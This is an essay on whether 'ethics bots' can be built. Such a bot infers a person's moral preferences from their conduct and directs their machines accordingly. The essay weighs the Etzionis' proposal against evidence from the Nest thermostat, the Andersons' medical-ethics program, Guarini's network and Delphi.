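# Can ethics bots be built? The objections in principle and the case for testing by construction

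## What an ethics bot is and what is in dispute

An ethics bot is a computer program that works out a person's moral preferences from what that person does, and then instructs the person's machines to follow them. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at George Washington University, and his son Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed the idea in 2016. They were thinking mainly of driverless cars, but meant it to cover any machine that makes decisions for its owner, including refrigerators. The proposal belongs to machine ethics, the study of how machines might come to act in morally acceptable ways. It is modest for that field, since the machine needs no morality of its own, but people still disagree about whether it is possible.

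In the standard example, from *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) imagine a bot that goes through thousands of items of information about a shopper, some from the public internet and some from her own devices. She buys recycled paper, drives a Prius (a hybrid car), gives money to the Sierra Club (an American environmental organisation), prefers local food and never buys Styrofoam cups. The bot concludes that she places a high value on protecting the environment. It then instructs her driverless car to buy only environmentally friendly fuel, to run the air conditioning only in hot weather, and to turn the engine off at stops, although nobody has asked her about this. Advertisers' programs already use roughly the same technique to guess what consumers want, but this bot works for the person whose data it analyses.

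### Why the Etzionis wanted one

A driverless car often has to make small moral choices, such as whether to stop for a hitchhiker or wake a sleeping passenger when its sensors detect an accident by the road. Someone has to supply the values for these choices, and the Etzionis considered who that could be.

The law settles many of the ethical choices a driverless car faces. Legislatures have decided that cars must stop at stop signs and may not tailgate, so the car only has to comply. But the law leaves open whether to pick up a hitchhiker, pay more for cleaner fuel, or lend the car to a friend.

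The Etzionis argued in 2016 that polling the community cannot reliably settle these remaining choices, because the results shift with the wording, the order of the questions, the setting and the person asking. Even the same people give rather different answers when asked the same question twice. If so, this is also a problem for the bot, which has to learn from the same people. People also agree less as questions become more specific. Many who want to protect the environment disagree about whether a car should idle at a stop sign. The Etzionis also opposed having cars learn from the conduct of millions of drivers, because the cars would pick up whatever is common on the roads, including speeding and road rage.

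Another option is to ask each owner how a device should behave. Tesla already lets drivers set the distance their car keeps from the one in front. But setting every device in the house this way would require too many choices. Facebook users complained about the complexity of five main privacy settings, and a Google representative had spoken of offering up to a hundred. Etzioni and Etzioni cite studies of retirement saving and organ donation in which most people kept the default, even when the choice was a simple yes or no. A bot would act on the owner's values rather than a manufacturer's without making her choose every setting.

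This is an argument by elimination. It shows at most that ethics bots are needed, which is no evidence that anyone can build them. The Etzionis suggest finding out by trying to build more, and they offer a thermostat that learns a household's habits as a simple ethics bot that already works.

### What falls outside the bot's job

The Etzionis' 2016 companion article, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, divides a community's values into two groups. Some, such as the bans on murder and theft, matter so much that the community enforces them by law. It leaves others to each person, such as whether to donate an organ, give to charity or volunteer. Ethics bots deal only with the second group. Other oversight programs, which the Etzionis call AI Guardians, would check that a car does not learn to speed from the traffic around it.

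This division is also their reply to the worry that a bot whose owner habitually speeds past schools will tell the car to do the same. They answer that it won't, because speed limits are not up to the owner. The law leaves to individuals only what society has judged, "rightly or wrongly", not to be significantly harmful.

The reply keeps the bot from breaking the law, but it does nothing about lawful selfishness, and the Etzionis do not claim that it does. In one of their own illustrations, the owner cares only about his own interest. His bot shops for the best quality at the lowest price, ignores the sellers' record on unsafe factories and pollution, and gives to charity only when the tax deduction or the goodwill makes up for the expense. That bot is working as its designers intended. The line between what the law requires and what it leaves to choice is also not always clear. Drivers must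 yield to pedestrians, but a considerate driver gives them more room than the law requires, and the Etzionis want the bot to decide how much extra room to leave.

The owner can override the bot at any time, and every such system must have an off switch. An owner who knows he has a temper could, however, set the bot in advance to refuse his commands when he tries to use the car for road rage, or to mute the horn if he leans on it too long. The bot would then enforce one of his preferences against another, so someone must already have decided which of the two counts as his.

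Finally, the bot extracts particular preferences and applies them, without deliberating or holding moral views. The Etzionis think that machines lack the attributes of a moral agent (a being that can judge right and wrong and answer for what it does), and that these would be very hard to implant. For the rare crash in which someone must be harmed and neither the law nor the bot gives guidance, the Etzionis would let the car choose at random and have no-fault insurance pay. The trolley problem, the dilemma about whether to kill one person to save five, is therefore not a test of an ethics bot.

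### Moral preferences, revealed and stated

A moral preference is a person's ranking of options on moral grounds, whether or not the ranking is correct. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, describe a diner, Flora, who wants to order whatever is best for animals and the environment. If she ranks the local beef above the imported salmon because she wrongly believes it has a smaller carbon footprint, that ranking is still her moral preference. The chapter also distinguishes two jobs a machine might be given. One is to bring a person's decisions into line with her own core values, and the other is to make her decisions morally better, whether or not they fit those values. If her values are badly misguided, a machine that does the first job well can fail at the second.

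An ethics bot is meant only to match decisions to its owner's values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) restates the familiar philosophical point that nobody can work out what people ought to do merely by studying what they do or believe, since they could be mistaken. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adds that preferences are also only facts about people, and may rest on prejudice. Both points seem right, but they are objections to offering the bot as a guide to right action, and the Etzionis claim only that it can find out what its owner prefers.

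The harder part of the definition is "on moral grounds". Someone who drives a Prius to save money has shown a preference, but not a moral one, and the purchase looks the same as one made for moral reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as things people construct from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is only a clue to the value behind it.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does, while a stated preference comes from what the person says, for instance in a survey. The Etzionis wanted bots to rely on revealed preferences, because attitudes correlate poorly with behaviour and people have trouble putting their preferences into words. If a man claimed to attend church every week but his car spent most Sunday mornings at the golf course, the bot would rely on the car's location. *Should I State or Should I Show?*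 (2026) provides recent support for their doubts about stated preferences. In its experiment, people conveyed their preferences to an AI system more effectively through their choices than through written instructions, and often did not recognise which method served them better.

Still, the golfer may sincerely think he ought to be in church. Perhaps he is weak-willed, and what he says is the better guide to his values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for aligning AI with human values, since a person's click on a link may not reflect anything he cares about. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* points out that addicts choose what harms them, and that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. So neither what a person says nor what he does can simply be taken as his moral preferences.

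### Four things "can be built" may mean

People who disagree about whether ethics bots are possible may have different achievements in mind. The dispute involves at least four requirements, and a program could meet one and fail the rest.

The least demanding requirement is that the bot predict a person's moral choices. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) uses a questionnaire of thirteen short scenarios. In one of them, the queueing machine at a post office breaks down just as you are leaving, a clerk starts writing out numbered cards by hand, and you have to decide whether to stop and help. A bot meets the requirement if it can predict often enough who will say they would help, even if it can't tell why. Some researchers want more. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) is an interview study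 in which 20 people discussed who should receive a donated kidney. It examines whether a model can capture how people weigh the considerations. According to the study, a model that can't may be less reliable and less trusted.

The Etzionis' definition also requires the bot to infer preferences from conduct. A perfect score on the post-office question would not show that a bot can do this if it had learned from other questionnaire answers. The program in *Value Faces* (2026) comes closer to this definition. It uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind today's chatbots) to interpret the digital traces people leave anyway and to show them which values they have displayed in different relationships. *Value Faces* leaves interfaces that help people act on the result to future work.

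The bot must then carry preferences over to new kinds of decision, such as from choosing between paper and Styrofoam to deciding whether to leave an engine idling. The Etzionis assume that people bring the same basic values to different pursuits, so one bot can serve for shopping, driving and volunteering. Donati and colleagues make a similar assumption and give a rule for carrying preferences over. They classify scenarios by which of four considerations each one involves: the effects on others, the effects on oneself, personal experience and respect for the law. Scenarios that involve the same considerations form a category, which makes sixteen categories (two to the power of four), and a preference learned in one scenario applies to every other scenario in its category. So a person who helps the clerk out of concern for others is treated as disposed to help in every scenario that involves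 only the effects on others.

One act of kindness at a post office is weak evidence for that conclusion, since someone who will spend two minutes on numbered cards may not give up a Saturday to help a neighbour move house. Predicting a particular act from a general value is no safer. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, gives the example of a shopper who holds the value of universalism, roughly a concern for all people and for nature. That shopper might buy from local businesses, choose eco-friendly products or pick whatever lasts longest, so a bot that has identified the value correctly can still choose the wrong product.

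The last requirement is that the person endorse the bot's findings on reflection. A bot might report to a man that over ten years he has given much less to charity than he thought. The finding is accurate and may predict next year's giving very well, but he is dismayed and tells his financial program to give more. The Etzionis count this kind of self-examination among the bot's benefits, but the example also shows that a person may not want his machines to follow an accurate record of his conduct. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that users could ever adequately confirm that such a system is serving their values, because its designers' choices shape its advice in ways that users cannot inspect. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people judge a chatbot's reading of their values from casual conversation, offers a partial remedy by requiring a human baseline to compare with the values the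 AI infers.

### Who holds what

The people building ethics bots think the project is feasible, though most of them are building something smaller than the Etzionis described. Donati and colleagues want a "software exoskeleton" that preserves a person's moral choices in dealings with autonomous machines. They still lack a procedure for checking whether someone's answer fits the reasons given for it, and for now they assume that one exists. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) assumes technical feasibility and lets users rank their own priorities for the robot. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) uses role-playing games and language models to describe people's moral profiles. These projects rely mainly on what people report or do in a staged exercise, so their success would be little evidence that a bot could infer preferences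 from ordinary life.

Philosophers and other critics oppose them, denying that a machine can learn morality at all. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) responds to Delphi, a program that issues moral judgements on situations people describe to it. The paper argues that ethics takes shape through continuing debate and dissent and is not a fixed thing to extract from public opinion. Others, in the tradition of Aristotle, hold that good choices require practical wisdom, a trained sense of what a particular situation calls for. The Etzionis agree with such critics that machines are not moral agents, but disagree with them about whether a program needs any moral understanding to work out what somebody else prefers.

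Other doubters would grant that a machine could in principle learn moral preferences, but object that the evidence can never be good enough. Some argue mathematically that the same behaviour fits many different sets of preferences, so no amount of observation will single out the right one. Others doubt the data, since people may answer the same moral question differently from one month to the next, and the situations in which a person's values matter most, such as emergencies, may come up too rarely in one life to leave a record.

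## The argument for building one to find out

The Etzionis knew that many readers would think they were asking too much of AI. In 2016 they acknowledged that programs that recommend films and books had not done well, even though such tastes are much simpler than moral preferences. If a program can't predict which film a woman would enjoy, it is hard to believe it could predict whether she would want her car to stop for a hitchhiker.

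A year later, the Etzionis still described the recommenders as works in progress and called ethics bots a research agenda. But they denied that moral preferences are equally hard to read in every area. They expected a person's idea of fairness to be very difficult to read, and privacy preferences to be easier, because most people fall into one of three groups. Some guard their privacy strictly, which shows in habits such as keeping several email addresses and changing their passwords often. Others will share personal information if the price is right, and the rest don't care. Sorting people into three groups does look easier than choosing among thousands of films, but a bot that knows its owner will share her data for the right price still has to find out what that price is.

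The comparison with films also overlooks that mistakes matter more for an ethics bot. A recommender offers a list for the viewer to choose from, so she can easily skip a bad suggestion. An ethics bot gives instructions to a machine, so a wrong guess takes effect unless the owner notices. A program that is right six times in ten might therefore be useful for recommending films but terrible as an ethics bot.

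### The argument in premises

The Etzionis' reply takes up only a few sentences. As a numbered argument it goes like this:

1. There seems to be no obvious logical reason, of a kind one could know without trying, why nobody could construct an ethics bot.
2. People have already built some very simple ones.
3. People cannot give their machines more than elementary ethical guidance without help from AI, so even a weak bot is better than none, unless someone thinks of another way to guide the machines.
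4. A bot that only approximates its owner's preferences will get closer to them as the technology improves.
5. So the best way to find out whether ethics bots are possible is to invest more in trying to build some.

The claim that a weak bot is better than no bot concerns whether ethics bots would be useful and has no bearing on whether they are possible. It does support trying to build one, but that support is weaker than it looks, as the history of the Etzionis' own example will show.

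The absence of an obvious logical obstacle is only weak evidence that ethics bots are possible. Many things involve no contradiction but still can't be built. For example, physics rather than logic rules out a machine that runs forever without fuel. Logical obstacles also aren't always obvious. The Etzionis are suitably cautious and say only that there seem to be no obvious ones.

The prediction that ethics bots will improve may well be right, but a bot can get better every year and still level off before its owner would trust it. People are also inconsistent, which may limit how well anything can predict them.

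That leaves the claim that simple ethics bots already exist, which matters most to whether ethics bots are possible. If these machines really are ethics bots, then the sceptic who says that no machine could be one is wrong, and the question is then how far the simple machines can be developed.

### Machines as experiments

The idea of settling such a question by construction is older than the Etzionis' proposal. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and soon dropped it. He pointed out that if the answer depends on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", then we should find it by taking an opinion poll, which is absurd. He asked instead whether a machine's responses can pass for those of a person, which became the Turing test. The new question has the advantage that somebody could build the machine and test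 it.

Like Turing, the Etzionis replace one question with another. They ask whether a program could read its owner's preferences and pass them on, rather than whether it could understand morality. But Turing gave an idea of what passing his test would look like, while the Etzionis never say how often a bot has to be right, or about what.

Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, described their whole field as one that learns by building. They regarded each new machine or program as an experiment, whose result comes from watching it run and analysing what it does. Because the builders designed it, they can also look inside and connect its behaviour to its structure, so they can learn a great deal from a single experiment. For example, a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, may fail because the number of possible steps grows too fast for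 it to search. The builders don't need to make a hundred copies to establish that statistically. They can find the flaw by inspecting the program after a few runs, then go on to the next attempt. Newell and Simon also treated their own main thesis as empirical. It holds that a system for manipulating symbols can have general intelligence if it is large enough and suitably organised. They said that it could be false, and that only evidence about the natural world could scientifically support or undermine it.

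The philosopher Don Howard applies this argument to morality in *Can Machines Become Moral?*, an essay in Big Questions Online. He holds that what AI can or cannot do is "always an empirical question", and warns that confident claims about what science will never achieve have a poor record. His example is the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in the 1830s that science could never reveal what the sun is made of. Scientists later found out through spectroscopy, which identifies chemical elements by the light they emit or absorb.

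"Always" seems too strong. Newell and Simon themselves marvel that two of the deepest insights into computing date from the 1930s, before modern computers existed. One was that a single machine could do anything that any machine can do. The other concerned what no machine can compute, and it was discovered by proof rather than by building machines. A sceptic with a proof of that kind about ethics bots could reasonably ignore every plan to build one. But the history of failed predictions does count against a sceptic who has only a strong feeling that morality isn't something a program could deal with.

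Comte's mistake is closer to the present case than Howard suggests. Comte thought we could never learn the sun's chemistry because nobody could collect a sample. He was wrong because the sun's elements can be identified from its light. Many doubts about ethics bots are also about access. The owner's reasons are in her head, and the bot has only her purchases and journeys. It can learn her reasons only if they can be inferred from her conduct, and Comte's error doesn't show that they can.

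Howard has another reason for building an ethics bot, which doesn't depend on success. He thinks people never understand something really well until they try to build it, and he regards moral programming as a laboratory for studying human morality. If he is right, even a failed ethics bot could be worth the money. Like the claim about weak bots, this argument supports making the attempt without giving any reason to expect it to work.

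### Why one success outweighs many failures

The claim that nobody can build an ethics bot covers every design anyone could try, so one working bot would refute it. A failed bot would be much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the fault may lie in that bot's design or data. Suppose a bot concludes that a man is ungenerous because it has records only of his card payments, when he gives away a good deal of cash. Its builders learn that they need better records, but nothing about whether ethics bots are possible.

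This may be too convenient for the optimists, because no number of failed bots can prove them wrong while the next design might still work. But builders can learn from the failures by examining why each bot failed, as Newell and Simon recommend. They could conclude little if fifty bots failed for fifty different reasons, but if all fifty mistook thrift for concern about the environment, whatever algorithm they used, the builders could reasonably suspect that purchases and journeys don't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

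A successful build settles the dispute only if both sides agree that the result is an ethics bot. A sceptic may accept that the machine works well but say it is only a control device, like a thermostat.

### What the Nest thermostat did

The Etzionis' thermostat is the Nest, which went on sale in October 2011. By 2017, they report, more than a million people had used it. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes the original model. Over about a week, the thermostat drew up a schedule based on users' changes to the temperature, and it kept revising the schedule as they made further changes. When its sensor had detected no movement nearby for about two hours, the thermostat treated the house as empty and switched to a temperature the user had chosen for when nobody was home.

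The Etzionis say the thermostat meets both requirements of an ethics bot, since it assesses people's preferences and imposes them on the heating and cooling system.

The thermostat does both, but not for everything it controls. It inferred which temperatures people liked at which times. But the user entered the temperature for an empty house, and the designers supplied the rule for switching to it. So the thermostat's most environmentally friendly behavior, saving energy when everyone was out, did not come from anything it had inferred about its owner.

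The Etzionis anticipate the question of what this has to do with morals. They answer that the thermostat lets people with different environmental values have the temperatures they prefer, and that it reduces the community's energy footprint. The smaller footprint doesn't make the thermostat an ethics bot, since loft insulation reduces it too and isn't one. The point about values is better, because some people do keep the house cool for the sake of the environment.

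Suppose three neighbours all keep their heating at 64°F (about 18°C). One worries about the climate, another is saving money, and the third sleeps better in the cold. The thermostat sets the same schedule for all three, and they are all happy with it, despite their different reasons. Now suppose the same program had to recommend fuel for their cars. The neighbour who worries about the climate would want the cleaner fuel and the thrifty one would want the cheapest, but the heating record doesn't show which neighbour is which. So the thermostat can follow preferences that some people hold on moral grounds, because those grounds make no difference to the heating. It partly meets two of the four requirements for an ethics bot, predicting choices and inferring preferences from conduct, but it doesn't apply a preference to a new kind of decision.

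### The greener setting that users rejected

Many users objected when Nest's designers tried going beyond what people had chosen. According to the Etzionis, the thermostat at one point chose settings that were within two degrees of what people preferred but better for the environment, and many people rejected them. Nest Labs' white paper *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) reports a similar reaction in trials before the product's launch. The company had assumed that users wanted to save energy, and turned the temperature down to levels they had never set. The users were unhappy, and the company concluded that the thermostat should not choose a temperature that the customer had not selected.

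That rule is sensible for a thermostat, but an ethics bot could not follow it. The shopper in the Etzionis' example never told her car to turn off the engine at stops. The bot is supposed to infer that preference from her recycled paper and her Prius. Nest had made its assumption about users in general rather than inferring it from each household's habits, so the episode doesn't show that a more personal guess would fail. Still, the designers of the thermostat that a million people used had deliberately kept it from making guesses of this kind.

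People accept some greener settings. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a feature that gradually adjusts the thermostat's schedule over several weeks, until heating and cooling use falls by 5–10% on average. Users can change the temperature back at any time. *Advice No. 5028-A*, a filing by the Californian gas company SoCalGas, cites Nest's own figures for a winter 2015 run in Massachusetts. Of the eligible thermostats, 54% completed the program, and temperature settings fell by an average of 1.3°F in three weeks.

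Some of these households may have wanted a cooler home all along, but others may not have noticed a change of about a degree spread over three weeks. A bot that moves people too slowly for them to notice is shaping their preferences instead of reading them. Even without such a program, a learning device can change the behavior it learns from. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, a report on a trial of Nest thermostats in Washington State between 2013 and 2015, found that people changed their temperature settings after the device arrived, some upwards and some downwards.

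### What it learned in people's homes

In 2012 Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households to find out what it was like to live with the thermostat. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. Most of the participants were well-off men with a strong interest in technology, so one would expect them, if anything, to get on with the device better than most people.

On the whole they liked it, but mainly because it looked good and they could control it from a phone. They were split on how well it learned. Nine participants said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of these kept regular hours or a steady temperature. Eight found that the learning did not work well. Several complained that it merely memorised what they had done.

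One man's pregnant daughter came to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat recorded the change but not the reason for it, and treated the lower temperature as the family's everyday preference. The man had been pleased with the device months earlier, but now he was thinking of removing it. Putting up with a colder house for his daughter's sake was a small act, but perhaps the most clearly moral one in the study.

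Another participant refused to let the thermostat learn because he thought his family set the heating needlessly high or low and often forgot to adjust it before going out. A bot that infers one person's preferences in a shared house has to work out who changed the setting. A third participant played with the new thermostat, saw the wild schedule it produced, deleted the schedule, and then limited himself to a few adjustments a day. He was now changing his behavior to suit the program, whereas the Etzionis wanted bots to study candid conduct.

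Many of the participants had hoped to save energy. But people mostly adjust a thermostat because they are uncomfortable, so the thermostat learned to keep them comfortable. One man said that his house stayed warm for longer than if he had controlled the heating himself. A simple statement of what he hoped for would have been a better guide than his behavior.

These results also suggest that a weak bot can be worse than none, even by its owner's own standards. In four of the ten diary households, the thermostat at some point failed to detect that everyone had gone out, so it kept heating or cooling the empty house. In Nest's own trials, starting the thermostat with a ready-made schedule led people to over-correct and use more energy than they would have with no starting schedule.

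The thermostat learned only from changes to the controls, and Yang and Newman grant that it could easily have used more data, such as who was at home or how sunny it was. But they argue that more data and better models would not fully solve these problems, because some behaviour is unpredictable and some situations are too rare to form a pattern. They suggest letting users flag an action as an exception, so that the device does not learn from it. This would have helped the man with the visiting daughter if he had remembered to do it.

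The 2014 redesign gives the other side some evidence that approximations improve. According to Nest Labs, the new program also used the room temperature, whether anyone was home, and the times when people left the controls alone. In a six-week trial, the company told all participants they were getting a new version but gave half of them the old one. Those who got the new version adjusted the temperature 8% less often and edited their schedules 31% less often. These are the manufacturer's own figures, but they are what one would expect if the thermostat had learned to fit people better.

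The trial also shows how hard it is to find out whether people endorse what a program has learned. Of those with the new version, 46% said they preferred it to the old one, but so did 36% of those who had been using the old version all along. The redesign also counted a lack of interaction as a sign of satisfaction, although the Etzionis themselves observe that most people stick with a default whatever it is. Finally, the new program gave more weight than the old one to changes that saved energy. That may be good for the planet, but it means the designers had put some of their own values into a program that was supposed to learn the user's.

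### A program with moral content

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a program to address a moral dilemma in medicine. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The health worker has three relevant duties, which are to respect the patient's autonomy, to prevent harm, and to do good. The Andersons scored each option on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

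The program subtracts the scores for accepting the refusal from the scores for trying again. Suppose trying again scores −1 for autonomy, +1 for preventing harm and +1 for doing good, while accepting the refusal scores +1, −1 and −1. The differences are then −2, +2 and +2. In this program, an ethical principle consists of one or more sets of minimum values for these differences. If the differences reach all the minimums in at least one set, trying again is the right thing to do.

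To find the minimums, the Andersons used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a logical rule to fit a set of examples. Their dilemma allows only 18 possible cases. They gave the program four of these with the better option marked, and the same four reversed as negative examples. The program started from the rule that every option is better than every other, and narrowed it until it fitted all the correct examples and none of the reversed ones. The result was the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to prevent harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. This principle also gave the right answer in the other 14 cases, judged by what the Andersons took to be the consensus among medical ethicists. As far as they knew, nobody had stated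 it before.

In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons describe putting a principle of this kind into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. A doctor or other overseer tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could cause, how much good it should do, and how soon the harm would come or the benefit disappear. As time passes, the robot recalculates how far each option satisfies or violates the three duties. It reminds the patient when the principle favours doing so, and emails the overseer if the patient keeps refusing and stands to suffer harm or lose a considerable benefit. The Andersons acknowledge that the robot has only a few options.

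They also answer the objection that ethics can't be computed. The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill thought that the right action was the one that produced the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure, which is a matter of adding and subtracting. So at least one plausible ethical theory is computable in principle, though most ethicists think it leaves out important things, such as justice. The reply is a good one, but it doesn't help an ethics bot, whose owner may never have had a theory.

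Unlike the thermostat, the Andersons' prototype program uses scores that stand for moral considerations, and it found a principle in four cases that carried over to new cases. But it learned from the judgements of ethicists, and people had already turned every case into numbers, so the program never had to identify from someone's actions which duties were at stake.

The Andersons chose cases on which they believed ethicists agree, and they think machines should not make decisions on their own where there is no such agreement. An ethics bot deals mostly with matters on which people differ, so its examples would have to come from its owner's past choices instead of ethicists' judgements. But owners are inconsistent. If a woman presses her father to take his pills on Monday and lets it go on Tuesday, in circumstances that get the same scores, no principle can fit both choices, and the search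 for one that fits every example will fail. Other learning methods tolerate some inconsistency, but they still have to treat one of the two choices as the exception.

### From a simple bot to a capable one

Etzioni and Etzioni are themselves wary of using prototypes to argue that machines can learn ethics. They describe an early driverless vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University that learned to drive on a highway after two or three minutes of training from a human driver. It could handle four-lane roads although it had trained only on one- and two-lane roads. They also mention a car built by the chip company Nvidia that drove itself after observing 72 hours of human driving. They refuse to treat either as a precedent for learning ethical conduct, because learning to respond to a traffic light differs in kind from coming to appreciate why one must take special care around a cyclist.

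Proponents of ethics bots can consistently say that their bot doesn't have to appreciate anything. But if learning to drive is no precedent for learning ethics, they need some argument that learning a heating schedule is a precedent for learning a person's values. The Carnegie Mellon vehicle is good evidence about four-lane roads because driving on them takes much the same skill as driving on two-lane roads, and because somebody tried it, whereas the Nest thermostat was tried only on temperature.

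The thermostat does prove that a program can turn its owner's conduct into instructions without a questionnaire, and that people will live with the results despite a fair number of mistakes. The Andersons' program proves that a machine can extract a moral principle from a handful of examples, at least when the examples are consistent and someone has scored them.

Neither result shows what would happen with more considerations. Programs like Newell and Simon's theorem prover can do well on small problems but be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities in larger ones, and the same could happen here. With three duties and five possible scores for each, there are 125 ways to describe an option. The philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a general list of seven duties, which would make 78,125. A program that generalises well doesn't need an example of each, but it would be surprising if four examples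 were still enough.

A larger version of either machine would also still be unable to infer the reasons behind a person's actions. If someone turns down the heating, for instance, it may be for the sake of the climate, the bill or a visiting daughter. The thermostat did without this judgement, and in the Andersons' program people had made it beforehand. Large language models can now attempt it, as the program in *Value Faces* does when it interprets a person's digital traces. A prototype that could do it reliably might be very small, since it would only have to learn, from how a woman heats her house and whatever else it could see of her life, whether she would pay more for cleaner fuel.

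## The objection that moral judgement cannot be learned by a machine

Several philosophers doubt that a program could infer much about a person's values, because they think a machine cannot learn moral judgement. Most of them argue against machines that would make moral judgements themselves, such as autonomous weapons, so how far their objection applies to ethics bots depends on how much moral judgement it takes to follow another person's preferences.

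### Rules, exceptions and exceptions to exceptions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes generalists, who think that principles are the best way to understand morality, from particularists, who deny this. Particularists are struck by how often principles have exceptions and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out, how often those exceptions have exceptions too. For example, it is wrong to lie, but perhaps not to a friend who asks whether you like her new haircut. If she has a job interview tomorrow and still has time to fix it, lying to her may be wrong after all.

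In his 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason", the philosopher John McDowell argued that however carefully someone wrote down what kindness requires, cases would turn up in which applying the rules mechanically would strike a kind person as wrong. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, goes further and denies that a consideration must always count in the same direction. For example, a man's hurry is usually a reason to give him a lift, but if he is hurrying because he has just robbed a shop, it is a reason to drive on.

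Purves, Jenkins and Strawser applied this line of thought to machines in 2015. They were writing about autonomous weapons, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can capture human moral judgement in a list of rules.
2. So moral judgement takes some further ability, such as perceiving that a fact matters morally, moral imagination, or adjusting one's principles and one's verdicts on cases until they fit together.
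3. Machines cannot have such abilities.
4. So no machine can reproduce human moral judgement.

If this objection is right, it also holds for an ethics bot, at least when the bot has to apply its owner's values in a situation nobody foresaw.

The best reply is that a machine doesn't need anyone to write the rules down. Programmers give a statistical learner examples, and training adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers fit the examples. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) recounts that when critics asked how anyone could learn right from wrong if morality had no general standards, Dancy himself pointed to artificial neural networks. These are statistical learners made of simple connected units whose connections grow stronger or weaker during training. Dancy suggested that they might learn from old cases how to classify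 new ones without using any general standard. If people could learn an uncodifiable morality this way, it is hard to see why the lack of a code should stop a machine.

### Jack, Jill and the moral case classifier

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, has been testing Dancy's suggestion since 2006. His simulations that year suggested that a network could classify moral cases without being given any principles, but that getting it to reclassify a case was harder.

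The network he described in 2013 deals with cases in which Jack or Jill kills the other or lets the other die, usually with motives or consequences included. It takes in each case phrase by phrase, and 24 units combine each new phrase with a running record of the earlier ones. A single output unit then gives 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible. If Jill kills Jack to make money, the correct answer is −1. If she kills him to defend herself and the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved, the correct answer is 1.

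In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The case represents abortion after rape, with Jack as the fetus. Guarini had trained the network to classify this case as impermissible, and it did. But when he measured how the network had arranged all 326 cases internally, this one lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. It shared features with many permissible cases, such as escaping an imposed burden, and these placed it nearer to them, although the killing outweighed those features in the final answer. Guarini thinks this might help to explain how people who oppose abortion after rape can change their minds when someone shows them a similar case that they find permissible.

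This is awkward for Dancy, since a consideration that pulls one way and can be outweighed looks like the kind of general standard he rejects. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* also uses network models to question his suggestion, and it introduces the idea of a "surveyable" standard, one of limited length and complexity, which helps to clarify the first premise of the argument against machines. McDowell may well be right that no surveyable set of rules captures kindness. A trained network is also finite, and its thousands or billions of numbers could be called a code, but nobody could survey it. Anyone who insists that nothing finite can capture moral judgement still has to explain how a human brain manages it.

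But Guarini's network is very limited, and he calls it "toy-like" himself. Someone reduced each case to a few stock phrases before the network classified it. The network also cannot give reasons for its answers on its own. An ethics bot of this kind could tell a man's car not to stop for a hitchhiker, but if he asked why, it could only give him the network's output of −1.

### The Delphi experiment

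In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, including Oren Etzioni, tried the same approach on a far larger scale, with situations described in ordinary English. They took a language model that had already learned to answer common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements to produce Delphi. The work was inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to collect many people's judgements about many cases and look for the patterns in them.

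Delphi handles exceptions well, which is respectable evidence against the view that a machine would apply its lessons mechanically. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, also describes a test on 259 situations with varying amounts of context. When extra context changed people's judgement of a simple act, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction. Agreement was 74.5% when the size of the change also counted.

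Crowdworkers (people doing small paid tasks online) judged a sample of 1,000 of Delphi's answers about situations that were not in its training data, and Delphi scored 92.8%. The language model GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored just over 79% without examples. All of these models are far behind the ones in use in 2026, so the comparison is a poor guide to what current models can do without special training.

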